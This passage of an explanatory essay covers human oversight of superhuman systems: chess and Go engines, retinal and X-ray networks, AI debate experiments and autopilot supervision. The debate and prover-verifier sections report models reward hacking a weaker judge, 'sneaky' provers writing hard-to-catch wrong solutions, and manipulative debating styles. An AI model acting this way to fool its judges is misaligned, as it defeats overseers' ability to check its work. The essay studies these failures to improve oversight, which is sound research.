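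Shin had far more time to think than KataGo and a two-stone handicap, which Lantz describes as roughly one extra move at the start. Three games on those terms cannot distinguish understanding from skill at calculation. Still, KataGo leaves the prepared lines so early that nobody could have memorized a whole game against it.

### Teaching by conversation

People have to guess why AlphaZero and KataGo choose a move. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) notes that newer models can justify their moves in English, and suggests that this may help people learn from them faster.

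*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes that a language model teach a person one of its own concepts, such as a chess strategy that no human knows. The model would give examples, answer questions and write quizzes to find out what the person has misunderstood. Researchers would then show the person new positions, ask whether the concept applies, and compare the answers with what the model computes. Researchers who teach doctors to recognize what a network detects in medical images face the same problem of finding out what the doctors have learned.

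This test would fill a gap in the AlphaZero experiment, where a grandmaster could find the right move for a reason unrelated to the concept. Suppose the concept applies in 10 of 20 new positions. Someone who guesses will get about 10 right, however strong a player they are, while someone who has grasped the concept should get nearly all of them right. The test would also help expose bad explanations. A language model can fluently explain a move in a way that has little to do with how it chose the move, and a student who believed that explanation would tend to misjudge the positions where it and the real concept give different answers.

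## Eye photographs and X-rays: predictions that doctors cannot make

In the AlphaZero study, a grandmaster's answer counted as right if it matched the program's move. Medical records often provide a firmer standard. For example, a neural network can predict a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Eye doctors who tried this did no better than guessing. The prediction has no medical use because the patient's sex is already on record, but researchers can use that record to check how often the network is right and whether people can learn to do the same.

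### Scoring a prediction against records

Google researchers came across this ability while looking for signs of heart disease. In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning* (2017; journal version 2018), Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues trained networks on photographs from 284,335 patients and tested them on about 13,000 others. For sex, the network's "area under the curve", or AUC, was 0.97. This means that, for a randomly chosen man and woman, the network gives the man the higher "male" score 97% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

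An AUC of 0.97 does not mean that the network classifies 97% of photographs correctly, though later papers sometimes describe it that way. In a second study, doctors trained a network with an automated Google tool and wrote no code. *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* (Korot, Pontikos and colleagues, 2021) reports that this network had an AUC of 0.93 but classified 86.5% of photographs correctly.

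That figure comes from UK Biobank, a study of mostly healthy volunteers that also supplied the training photographs. The doctors then tested the network on patients at Moorfields Eye Hospital in London, many of whom had disease at the fovea, the small spot in the retina that gives the sharpest vision.

| Test photographs | Number | Classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| UK Biobank | 1,287 | 86.5% |
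| Moorfields, all | 252 | 78.6% |
| Moorfields, no disease at the fovea | 144 | 85.4% |
| Moorfields, disease at the fovea | 108 | 69.4% |

The overall Moorfields score therefore depends on the mix of patients. A clinic where four in five patients had disease at the fovea could expect a score of about 73%. Eye doctors can see such disease, so they can know when to trust the network less even though they cannot make the prediction themselves. This partly answers Duede's worry that a test score does not show when a network will fail. But Korot and colleagues found this weakness only because they thought to sort the photographs by foveal disease, and the network may have other weaknesses that nobody has looked for.

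People also need to know what the records mean to judge the network's answers. UK Biobank took each participant's sex from a central registry, and some participants later changed the entry. For one test photograph, the participant's recorded sex differed from their genetic sex. The network's answer matched the genetic sex, but the researchers counted it as an error because it didn't match the record.

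A score also does not show how the network reaches its answers. Poplin and colleagues trained another network to predict who would have a major cardiovascular event, such as a heart attack, within five years. Its AUC was 0.70, compared with 0.72 for SCORE, a standard risk calculator that uses facts such as age and blood pressure. Combining the two gave 0.72, no better than SCORE alone, possibly because the network mainly estimated age and blood pressure from the photograph and found little else that helps predict these events. But only 105 patients in the test had an event, so a small benefit could have gone unnoticed.

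### What heat maps show

To find out what a network uses, researchers often make a heat map, which colors the parts of an image that most influenced the answer. Poplin and colleagues showed 100 heat maps for each prediction to three ophthalmologists, who did not know what the network was predicting. The doctors agreed that the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, was highlighted in 78% of the maps for sex, and the blood vessels in 71%. They also noted nonspecific highlighting, such as an even glow over the whole image, in half of those maps and in 99% of the maps for body mass index.

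The researchers trained smaller, less accurate networks only to make these maps, so the maps may not describe the network that scored 0.97. Even an accurate map shows only where a network found information, not what the information was. At the optic disc, the network could be using the disc's size, shape, color or edge, or the vessels that cross it.

Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020), in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, made maps more directly. They trained their own network, which classified 82.9% of photographs correctly, then covered one small patch of a photograph at a time with a gray square and recorded how the answer changed. The area around the optic disc mattered a lot in 80% of 120 photographs, and the center of the macula, the region around the fovea, mattered a lot in about half.

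They still had to guess what the network had detected there. Colleagues had suggested many possibilities, including traces of mascara. One serious idea was that the network detected a patchwork of cells in women's retinas. Most women have two X chromosomes, and each cell switches one off, so different cells use different copies. Women with Turner syndrome have only one X chromosome and therefore no patchwork. If the network relied on the patchwork, it should often have classified them as male, but it classified 33 of 36 photographs of their retinas as female.

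Dieck and colleagues also marked the fovea and the optic disc by hand in 15,000 photographs, and found that their sizes and positions overlapped too much between the sexes to explain the result. After examining hundreds of photographs that the network had classified confidently, they noticed that the vessels tend to leave the optic disc at different angles in men and women. So the maps narrowed down where to look, but people had to come up with each explanation and test it.

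### Starting from what doctors can measure

Dieck and colleagues were replying to a paper of the same title, *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, by Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues (2020), who had worked in the opposite direction. Yamashita's group started with 39 measurements that eye doctors already understood, taken from photographs of 76 men and 36 women with an average age of about 26. They then fitted a formula that multiplies some of these measurements by fixed weights and adds up the results. A higher total means the eye is more likely to be a man's. The formula's AUC was 0.78.

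Unlike a neural network, the formula shows how much each measurement counts. Most of the difference between its totals for the average man and the average woman comes from color. The area around the optic disc is redder in men and has more green and blue in women. Yamashita and colleagues suggest that this is because men have a thinner choroid, the layer behind the retina, so its large blood vessels show through more.

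Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, object that the study tested about 40 measurements on one group of people without correcting for the number of tests. At the usual 5% threshold, about two of 39 would pass by chance. Since 25 passed, chance can't account for most of the result. The 25 are less impressive than they sound, though, because many measure color at neighboring spots, and some of the weaker findings, such as the rounder optic disc in men, could well be due to chance.

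Delavari and colleagues also object, more importantly, that even if men's retinas are redder, the network may not use redness. Dieck and colleagues' work suggests that a network doesn't need redness. Their processing largely evened out differences in color between photographs, and their network still got 82.9% right. They concluded that networks must also use features that "remain unknown or even unconceivable to us".

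### Teaching people what the network found

Delavari and colleagues wanted to use a network to find features that held up in new photographs and that people could learn. They trained one to predict sex from 3,306 eye photographs, far fewer than Poplin and colleagues had, and its AUC was only 0.66 on one test set and 0.73 on another. They then made heat maps, and they altered photographs to make the network more confident that the eye was a man's. The altered photographs had a sharper optic disc and new thick, tube-like shapes that resembled blood vessels.

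The researchers treated these pictures as a source of ideas, not as explanations. They wrote down 14 specific guesses, such as that men have a larger optic disc, and measured each one in 100 photographs the network had never processed. Nine of the predicted differences appeared, and five of those appeared again in another 400 photographs. In men, the vessels had more forks, more branches and a greater total length, and covered more of the upper outer part of the retina. The area around the optic disc was also darker in men.

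The optic disc was about 11% larger in men in the first set of photographs, but only about 3% larger in the second, which could easily be chance. The differences that held up in the second set were small. Software counted an average of 349 forks and similar points in men's vessels and 333 in women's, but the counts varied so much that a randomly chosen man would have more than a randomly chosen woman only about 58% of the time.

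Twenty-six ophthalmologists and 31 people with no experience of retinal photographs then took a test. In each of 100 trials, they saw a man's and a woman's retina side by side and tried to pick the man's, without feedback. They then trained for about 15 minutes, studying descriptions and pictures of the new features and practicing on 50 pairs, with the right answer shown after each. Finally, they took another test of 100 pairs, again without feedback.

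| | Before training | During practice | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 ophthalmologists | 51.6% | 74.3% | 65.9% |
| 31 non-experts | 52.0% | 80.2% | 66.2% |

Before training, neither group did significantly better than guessing. Afterward, both groups chose correctly about two-thirds of the time. This is better evidence of learning than the gains of the four grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's moves, because there were many more participants and the right answers did not depend on the network's output. But everyone received both the descriptions and the practice, so the experiment does not show which one helped, and practice alone might have worked just as well.

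The ophthalmologists' experience gave them no advantage. Delavari and colleagues compare this with a study by Biederman and Shiffrar on telling the sex of day-old chicks, which was thought to take years to learn. Novices did about as well as professionals after a short explanation of one distinguishing feature. In both cases, finding the feature may be harder than using it. That counts against the reproduction requirement, since these people could use a feature they had failed to find on their own.

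An AUC measures how often someone shown a man's and a woman's photograph can tell which is which, so the trained participants' score of 66% corresponds to an AUC of 0.66. They therefore did about as well as the small network behind the features, and Delavari and colleagues suggest that people may have learned everything they could from it. Similar scores don't establish this, because the people and the network could have been right about different pairs. Both scored far below the best network, which had an AUC of 0.97.

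People learned less in an online quiz by Dieck and colleagues. About 200 participants read a tutorial on features such as the angle between vessels, practiced on 50 photographs with feedback, and then judged 50 more. They averaged 54%, and the best scored around 70%. The quiz was harder because it showed one photograph at a time instead of a pair. By a standard calculation, someone who gets 66% of pairs right would get about 61% of single photographs right. That is still better than 54%, possibly because Delavari and colleagues taught more features.

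### The unexplained part of the signal

More recent studies have extended these results without fully explaining them. In *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2025) trained networks to predict sex from photographs of retinas damaged by diabetes. They matched men and women for age, ethnicity, blood sugar and severity of disease so that the networks could not easily rely on those differences. The AUCs were 0.72 and 0.75. The heat maps highlighted mainly the macula in women, and the optic disc and outer vessels in men.

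This led the researchers to suggest that diabetes may damage men's and women's eyes differently, with more swelling of the macula in women. But the maps do not show whether the networks detected swelling or something else in the same place, and the researchers present the idea as a hypothesis for others to test.

Yamashita's group fitted a new formula of the same kind, with 42 measurements, to 1,653 healthy eyes from residents of the Japanese island of Kumejima, all aged 40 or over, and it had an AUC of 0.80. The group also used the formula to rate how "masculine" or "feminine" each eye looks. In *Relationship between fundus sex index obtained using color fundus parameters*, Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues (2024) found that men with more masculine eyes were no taller than other men, and the same was true of women, so the formula isn't just measuring body size.

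Age matters more. In *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking*, Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues (2026) note that the same approach scored 56.3% for a group of children aged eight and a half, and 73.1% for the same group three years later. They suggest that sex hormones may change the retina around puberty, though they have not tested this directly. They also write that the features behind the networks' predictions are still hard to identify.

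The retina's depth may be part of the answer. Another 2026 study, *Effects of age, sex, and axial length on macular structure and perfusion*, found that women's maculas are thinner than men's even after adjusting for eye length. Scans show thickness well, but photographs show it only indirectly. According to the review *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology*, Munk and colleagues' network had an AUC of 0.80 when predicting sex from photographs and 0.90 from three-dimensional scans. This fits the idea that depth is informative, but the networks that do well with photographs may be using something else.

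### Race in X-rays

Researchers found some features that people can see in the retina, but almost none in a similar case. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict whether patients had described themselves as Asian, Black or White. The AUCs for chest X-rays were between 0.91 and 0.99, including in tests on patients from a different hospital system.

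The researchers treat race as a social rather than biological category, so it is surprising that a lung X-ray contains so much information about it. They tested several explanations.

| Possible explanation | What the researchers tried | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Body build | Predicting race from body mass index alone | 0.55 |
| Disease | Predicting race from the diagnoses alone | 0.61 at most |
| Breast density | Predicting race from density and age, for mammograms | 0.61 |
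| Several factors together | Predicting race from age, sex, disease and body build | 0.65 at most |
| Bone density | Removing the brightest parts of the X-ray, such as bone, and using the rest | 0.94–0.96 |

In the first four rows, a low number counts against the explanation, because the factor alone predicts race much less well than the images do. In the last row, a high number counts against it, because the network predicted race almost as well after the researchers tried to remove the bone from the images, though they acknowledge that some may have remained. Disease is harder to dismiss than the table suggests. The network did about as well on patients whose X-rays showed no disease, but a network trained on data with equal disease rates across races reached only 0.75. Disease, or something that varies with it, may therefore contribute.

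Heat maps did not help, because no region stood out consistently. When the researchers covered the highlighted areas, the AUC fell but stayed at 0.67 or above. In most cases, the networks did almost as well with one ninth of the X-ray as with the whole image. They also did well on images that the researchers had filtered until the radiologists on the team could not recognize them as X-rays. Because no specific feature had been identified, nobody could design a lesson like the one the ophthalmologists had.

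Gichoya and colleagues describe a widely held but unspoken belief among radiologists that recognizing race from medical images is almost impossible. This belief is weaker evidence of doctors' ability than the test Delavari and colleagues gave to ophthalmologists, but it shows what radiologists are likely to assume when they use AI.

### A signal that doctors cannot watch for

The danger is that a network trained to find disease might also learn to recognize a patient's race, which could affect its diagnoses. Gichoya and colleagues cite earlier work by Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues, which found that AI systems reading chest X-rays wrongly labeled Black patients and female patients as healthy more often than White patients and male patients.

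Suppose a system misses a disease in 10 of every 100 White patients who have it and in 20 of every 100 Black patients who have it. Radiologists can read the X-rays themselves, so they may see the disease in a missed case and overrule the system. But they cannot see that the patient's race influenced the system's answer, because the error looks like any other. If the system relied instead on a visible label in the corner of the X-ray, an alert radiologist might become suspicious.

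People can still discover the difference without knowing what the network detects. If a hospital compares the system's answers with later diagnoses and sorts the errors by race, the 10% and the 20% will show up once there are enough cases. But counting the errors does not reveal what causes the difference. The system might recognize race and use it, or it might have learned from records in which doctors had missed the disease more often in Black patients.

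Gichoya and colleagues go further than their evidence when they write that AI systems "appear to make use of this capability" to produce different results for different races. Their experiments show that networks can recognize race, and earlier studies show that some diagnostic systems work less well for some groups. Both could be true without one causing the other. To connect them, researchers would have to show that a diagnostic system's answers change when the information about race changes.

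That is difficult to test because the information is hard to remove. For the same reason, Gichoya and colleagues doubt that developers can make a system "colorblind" by deleting the features that reveal race. They recommend checking each system's performance by race, sex and age, and including patients' self-reported race in medical image collections. A hospital that leaves race out of its records to avoid bias would make this kind of bias harder to find.

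## Debate experiments: judges who cannot work out the answer

Radiologists cannot tell when a patient's race has influenced a network's answer. A second AI system might help in such cases by pointing out errors in the first one's answers. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed in *AI safety via debate* that two equally capable AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question, and that a human judge who knows less than either decides who wins. Goldman's novice also hears two experts disagree, but cannot set the rules of their argument or train them to win it. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

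### A debate about an unread story

In the best-known experiments, the judge answers a question about a short story that only the debaters have read. The debate below is invented, but it follows the rules used in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023).

The question is why Mara, an engineer on a stranded spaceship, cuts the wire to the radio. Ana has to argue that Mara doesn't want to be rescued. Ben has to argue for the right answer, that she is saving power for the heaters. The judge starts by giving each answer a 50% chance of being right.

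Ana and Ben write their opening statements without seeing each other's. Ana quotes a line in which Mara cuts the wire just before the captain reaches the radio. Ben quotes one about the battery, which can run the heaters or the radio but not both. Software marks both quotations as genuine. The judge moves to 65% for Ben and asks whether Mara ever wanted to go home. Ana quotes the captain shouting that she never did. Ben points out that the captain does not yet know about the battery, and quotes a later passage in which Mara reconnects the radio at sunrise, when the solar panels start working. The judge ends the debate at 90% for Ben.

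Everything Ana quoted was in the story. A judge who heard only from her would have had to think to ask about the battery.

The judge's score is the base-2 logarithm of the probability they assigned to the right answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round. A judge loses about 0.15 points for being 90% sure of the right answer and about 3.3 for being 90% sure of the wrong one. Judges therefore do best by reporting how sure they really are and stopping when another round is unlikely to change their minds much.

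### How a quick check can settle a long dispute

The theory behind debate concerns judges who can do only quick checks. A judge like this can check proposed factors of 8,051 with one multiplication. Other answers have no such short proof, but two debaters may still be able to narrow their dispute to something the judge can check.

Irving and colleagues use the example of counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims that there are 19 primes from 1 to 64, when there are really 18. The rules require her to split the range in half and give a count for each half. Her two counts must add up to 19, so at least one is wrong. Bob picks a wrong one, and Alice has to split that range too.

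| Range in dispute | Alice's count | Her counts for the two halves | True counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–64 | 19 | 11 + 8 | 11 + 7 |
| 33–64 | 8 | 4 + 4 | 4 + 3 |
| 49–64 | 4 | 1 + 3 | 1 + 2 |
| 57–64 | 3 | 2 + 1 | 1 + 1 |
| 57–60 | 2 | 1 + 1 | 0 + 1 |
| 57–58 | 1 | 1 + 0 | 0 + 0 |

Alice is now committed to 57 being prime. The judge notices that 57 = 3 × 19, so Bob wins. The judge has done six additions and checked one number, without counting any primes. Because each split halves the range, a dispute about the first trillion numbers would take about 40 splits.

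If Alice had given the true count, all her later counts could have been true, and Bob would have had no false count to challenge. Her best strategy is therefore to tell the truth from the start. But a judge who accepts her count for this reason still can't explain why there are 18 primes and not 19.

Irving and colleagues prove that debate can settle any problem in the class PSPACE if both sides argue as well as possible. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes, including perfect play in a version of Go with a limited number of turns. A novice cannot tell whether AlphaZero's move is good, but can watch two copies of the program play on from it and count the score at the end.

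The researchers describe this result as only an analogy for debates in ordinary language. People make mistakes that a checking algorithm does not, and real debaters do not play perfectly. In particular, the proof assumes that Bob always knows which half is wrong.

### Judges who lacked the text

Michael and colleagues recruited 19 people, most of them from New York University's debate team, to act as debaters and judges. For comparison, some judges instead questioned a single adviser, who had to argue for the wrong answer half the time without the judge knowing when. Judges picked the right answer in 84% of the debates and 74% of the sessions with one adviser. They almost always started with about 50% confidence in either answer, so without help they would have been guessing. On average, a debate revealed only 3.5% of the story.

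The researchers also examined the judges' mistakes. In 52% of the mistakes with one adviser, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest adviser. In 46% of the mistakes in debates, the honest debater had not made good use of the evidence, and in a third the judge had stopped too early. Each set contained only about 25 mistakes, so these figures are rough, but they suggest that better debaters and more patient judges would have raised the debate score.

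When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate no longer had an advantage. GPT-4 quoted little new evidence and argued unconvincingly for wrong answers, so a single dishonest adviser was easy to catch.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got better results from AI debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. They had a model write 16 versions of each argument and used the one another model rated most persuasive.

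| Judges and debaters | No adviser | One adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People judging people (Michael and colleagues) | about 50%, from starting estimates | 74% | 84% |
| People judging GPT-4 (Michael and colleagues) | about 50%, from starting estimates | 80% | 78% |
| People judging AI (Khan and colleagues) | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| AI judging AI (Khan and colleagues) | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Khan and colleagues also found that more persuasive debaters made AI judges more accurate, while more persuasive single advisers made them less accurate. This supports the claim that the truth is easier to defend, at least when an opponent can respond. But the result depended on the software that verified quotations. Without it, the researchers point out, a dishonest debater could have made up a different story.

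A single adviser who is wrong half the time is also a weak baseline. A judge who simply followed an ordinary AI assistant that was right 90% of the time would be more accurate than the judges in any of these debates. Debate is more useful when the judge has no good way of knowing how often the assistant is right.

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested debate on nine tasks, including mathematics, programming and logic, using weaker AI models as stand-ins for human judges. The judges did better with debate than with a single adviser on every task. Compared with letting the judge answer alone, debate clearly helped only when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, and it made little or no difference on the other tasks.

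So judges in the story experiments may have benefited mainly because the debaters found the relevant passages for them. That helps a judge who hasn't read the text, but a judge who lacks the skill to assess the reasoning may not know what to make of the evidence even after seeing it.

### Expert questions and misleading arguments

In October 2026, two studies tested human judges under harder conditions. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used ten specialist topics in science and technology, such as "mirror life", hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules. The debaters were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. The 507 participants were not experts, and about half started with a false general belief about their topic.

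Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before a debate to 57.6% afterward. In the group that had one adviser, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. The rise after debate is statistically significant, but those judges started below the 50% expected from guessing and finished less than eight points above it. Judging from the percentages, the groups had only about 90 and 80 people, so the nine-point gap between their final scores could easily be chance.

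Khan and colleagues' judges did much better with debate, and their confidence was also more informative. Those who were at least 75% confident after a debate were right 94% of the time, compared with 74% in Carro and colleagues' study. One likely reason is that the debates in Carro and colleagues' study had no story to quote from, so judges could not rely on verified quotations and had no easy way to check an assertion about mirror life.

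Carro and colleagues also tested whether people could apply what they had learned, by having another group read a debate and then answer a different question on the same topic. This group was right 58.4% of the time, which was not significantly better than guessing. The researchers suggest that the benefit of debate carries over, because this score is close to the 57.6% achieved by people who answered the question they had read about. But the study was too small to rule out a difference of more than ten points between the two groups in either direction.

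Combining several people's verdicts worked better. When the researchers weighted votes by confidence, group accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting judges discuss the debate with one another did not help. Among AI judges without planted beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while the much smaller Gemma-3-4B fell from 72% to 48%.

The other study tested whether a debater can win through style. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people read AI debates about who committed the crime in a detective story. In most debates, one side used a manipulative style, such as needless jargon, extra length or faulty logic. This moved verdicts toward that side by an average of 8.6 percentage points, whether or not it accused the real culprit. The researchers kept only manipulations that changed the verdict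 of at least one AI model, so less carefully chosen rhetoric might have a smaller effect.

Judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute this to speaking order, but they used only four stories. The truthful side always spoke first in the same two, which may just have been easier.

Either way, the judges as a whole did barely better than guessing. The rules may have contributed, because they banned new evidence from the final statements. An honest debater could not end by quoting a passage the judge had not yet seen, as Ben did with the sunrise. Evidence seems to matter. Among people who later explained their verdicts, those who cited physical evidence had been right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest.

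The best results with human judges still come from questions about stories the judges have not read, with quotations from the text verified. There is some evidence that debate also helps people with expert-level questions, but the benefit is smaller and less certain.

Research with AI judges suggests that debate might help when a critic is better than the judge at recognizing wrong answers and the judge checks what the critic says. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used programming problems and visual puzzles in which the judge could see everything the debaters saw. One model proposed an answer, and another, the critic, said whether it was right and why. This helped the judge in three of the five pairings of models, and both conditions held in those three. A critic might, for example, give an input on which a program fails, and the judge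 could work through that input. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to repeat the critic's opinion without checking it.

As the researchers say, five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern matches Fok and Weld's theory that explanations help when they let people verify an answer. The judge also gained almost as much from one criticism as from a full debate, so the exchange between debaters may matter less than having something specific to check.

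Debate may be more valuable during training, when a model has many chances to learn what fools its judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), a weaker AI judge rewarded a model for mathematical solutions that seemed right. The rewards kept rising, but after a while the share of correct answers fell, because the model had learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted.

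Adding a critic kept the judge accurate for much longer. With it, the model's best score was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded the model using the true answers. But the critic could also fool the judge, and in early trials without a word limit it won almost every time by writing more and more.

### Flaws that nobody can find

Debate also has a theoretical problem. When Alice miscounted the primes, Bob knew which half to attack, but in other disputes he may know that her argument contains a mistake and be unable to find it. The researcher Beth Barnes called this the problem of "obfuscated arguments" in 2020, after it came up in experiments.

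Suppose Alice claims that a 600-digit number is prime, but it is the product of two different 300-digit primes. A computer can quickly show that the number is not prime, without finding its factors. Alice divides the possible divisors up to the number's square root into ten ranges and claims that none contains a divisor. Exactly one of these ten claims is false, but finding out which could mean factoring the number, and nobody has publicly factored a well-chosen number that long. If Bob guesses, he will probably challenge a true claim and lose. In this case he could show the judge the quick test instead, but other disputes may have no such test.

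The 2018 proof avoided the problem by assuming that the debaters had unlimited computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents rules under which an honest debater needs only a realistic amount. However, the debaters must write out their whole argument in a form that people could check, which loses much of the advantage of narrowing a dispute.

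*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) offers a different solution. Bob now estimates how likely each claim is to be true, rather than having to find the false one. Alice must then say which of his estimates is wrong and whether it is too high or too low.

In the example, Bob knows that exactly one of the ten claims is false but has no idea which. He therefore gives each a 90% chance of being true, and gives all ten together no chance. Suppose Alice picks a claim and says that 90% is too low. If the claim turns out to be true, she gains 0.1 points. If it turns out to be false, she loses 0.9. Unless she knows where the flaw is, she will gain 0.1 nine times out of ten and lose 0.9 once, which averages out to zero. So she gains nothing by hiding a flaw that she cannot find herself. (Under the full rules, Alice breaks the chosen claim into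 smaller ones and the process repeats, until a person judges a single small claim. Alice is also rewarded for a first answer that agrees with Bob's estimate.)

For an honest Alice to win, her argument must be "stable", meaning that small doubts about its parts do not add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. If 20 out of 30 studies find that a drug works, four of those 20 could be wrong and most studies would still support the drug. But a single false step ruins a proof. If the 600-digit number really is prime and Alice honestly argues for this using the ten ranges, Bob can again give each claim a 90% chance of being true and all ten together no chance. He is then only slightly wrong about each claim but completely wrong about the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could use a proof assistant for mathematical steps and save this kind of debate for less exact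 evidence.

The solution also requires that an honest debater can answer every smaller question that comes up, that the person judges the last claim correctly, and that training brings the debaters close to their best strategies. Even then, the guarantee holds only on average over many questions. It could help developers train honest systems, but a judge in a single debate could still pick the wrong side.

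False arguments lose on average even if they are unstable, so the stability requirement may make the method reject a good argument but does not help a bad one win. The definition of stability was hard to get right. An early version of the paper had a mistake that undermined the main theorem, and three of the authors later found and fixed it.

### Training AI to write checkable answers

Developers can also train a model to make its own answers easier to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a small model to tell right solutions from wrong ones. They also trained a larger model to write solutions that the small model would accept, with correct solutions required in its "helpful" role and incorrect ones in its "sneaky" role.

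The researchers then gave solutions to people with limited time to check them. As training went on, people became more accurate at judging the helpful solutions, although the training had used only the small model as a reader. They became less accurate at judging the sneaky ones. Skill at writing for a weaker reader can therefore also make a wrong answer harder to catch.

Training a model to be both correct and easy to check can make it less accurate than training it only to be correct. Researchers call this loss the "legibility tax". *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) describes a way to avoid it, in which one model solves the problem and another learns to rewrite the solution to make it easier to check. In the experiments, the solutions became clearer without a loss of accuracy, but the researchers have not yet measured how much this helps people.

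It is also unclear how well such methods will work on harder problems. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) calls it plausible that people will find solutions harder to check as the problems get harder. If so, researchers will need to find out whether correct reasoning has become difficult to follow or whether the models have started to persuade readers with bad arguments.

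## Aviation: taking over from the autopilot

Unlike the judges in the debate experiments, who could not have worked out the answers themselves, airline pilots have all learned to fly. An autopilot does most of the flying, and the pilots watch it and take over if something goes wrong. The question is whether people who could once do a task can still supervise a machine that does it.

### Bainbridge's argument

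In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) argued that designers automate whatever they can and leave people with the rest, which usually means monitoring the machine and taking over when it fails. She explained why this role is harder than it looks. Most of her examples come from industrial plants, where operators control continuous processes, and some come from cockpits.

Taking over requires skill, and skill fades without use. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly with a few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots in both directions. Someone who has only watched for years may have become a beginner again. People take over when something is wrong, so they need more skill than usual even though lack of practice has left them with less.

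They also start with little information. Operators who ran plants by hand often arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. A person who has to take over at once cannot do that.

People monitoring a display where almost nothing happens cannot stay attentive for more than about half an hour. An alarm therefore has to detect problems, and then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Requiring operators to keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

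Even an attentive operator needs to know what the machine should be doing. If a company installed a computer because it decides faster and takes more into account than a person can, the operator cannot rework its decisions in real time and can judge only whether they seem acceptable. Bainbridge asked how human judgment could be good enough to assess decisions it was not good enough to make, and called this "an impossible task".

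Bainbridge's argument amounts to a reproduction requirement for supervisors, because it implies that only someone who is controlling a process can supervise it properly. This is too strong as a general claim. A pilot cannot recalculate the autopilot's adjustments, but can see that the plane is 500 feet above its assigned altitude. The pilot checks the result rather than the method, as with the factors of 8,051. Bainbridge considered displaying the target values to operators, but pointed out that a computer that can calculate the targets can also compare them with the actual values. The operator is then needed mainly when the computer's targets are wrong, and the display doesn't help in that case.

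Bainbridge argued that if people must follow a computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to make them by methods and at a speed that people can follow, even if this is less efficient. Researchers now call a similar tradeoff in AI the "legibility tax". She also suggested that operators control the process by hand for a short time each shift, or practice on a simulator. At one plant she knew of, operators switched the process to manual at night unless managers stayed to stop them.

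Bainbridge also worried that later operators would lack the experience of the first people to monitor automated plants, who had previously run them by hand. She concluded that operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training, because they rarely get to practice on a real failure.

### Which flying skills fade

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots had an average of about 17,800 hours of flying experience. All said they had trained thoroughly in flying by hand from basic instruments. But only two still practiced, even occasionally, with both the autopilot and the flight director off. (The flight director is a display that shows pilots how to move the controls.)

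The pilots' control of the plane had held up fairly well. While flying an arrival by hand from basic instruments, they strayed more than 10 knots from an assigned speed in 7 of 48 cases and more than 300 feet from an assigned altitude in 5 of 48. With the autopilot on, the figures were 4 and 1. These differences were not statistically significant, although a study of 16 pilots could easily miss a moderate decline.

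The pilots did worse at the mental work of flying. In another test, they had to navigate without the computer that normally tracks the plane's position and directs it to the next point on the route. Fifteen of the 16 could still tune in a radio beacon, and 15 could fly to it. But seven missed or misjudged the point at which they should abandon the landing, and six did not fly the heading printed on the chart for an abandoned landing. Only one pilot made no errors.

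The pilots remembered how to use the old equipment, but many lost track of where they were and what came next. Casner told Inside Science that a pilot has to "build that picture, rely on it, and update it", and called this intellectual work.

The researchers then made three kinds of instruments fail, after secretly disabling the warnings that normally report such failures.

| What failed | Pilots who noticed a problem | Pilots who compared other instruments | Pilots who found the cause | Result |
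|---|---|---|---|---|
| One altimeter | 16 of 16 | 11 | 13 | 12 strayed from their altitude |
| One heading indicator | 15 | 10 | 9 | 6 strayed from their heading |
| All airspeed displays | 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 came close to a stall |

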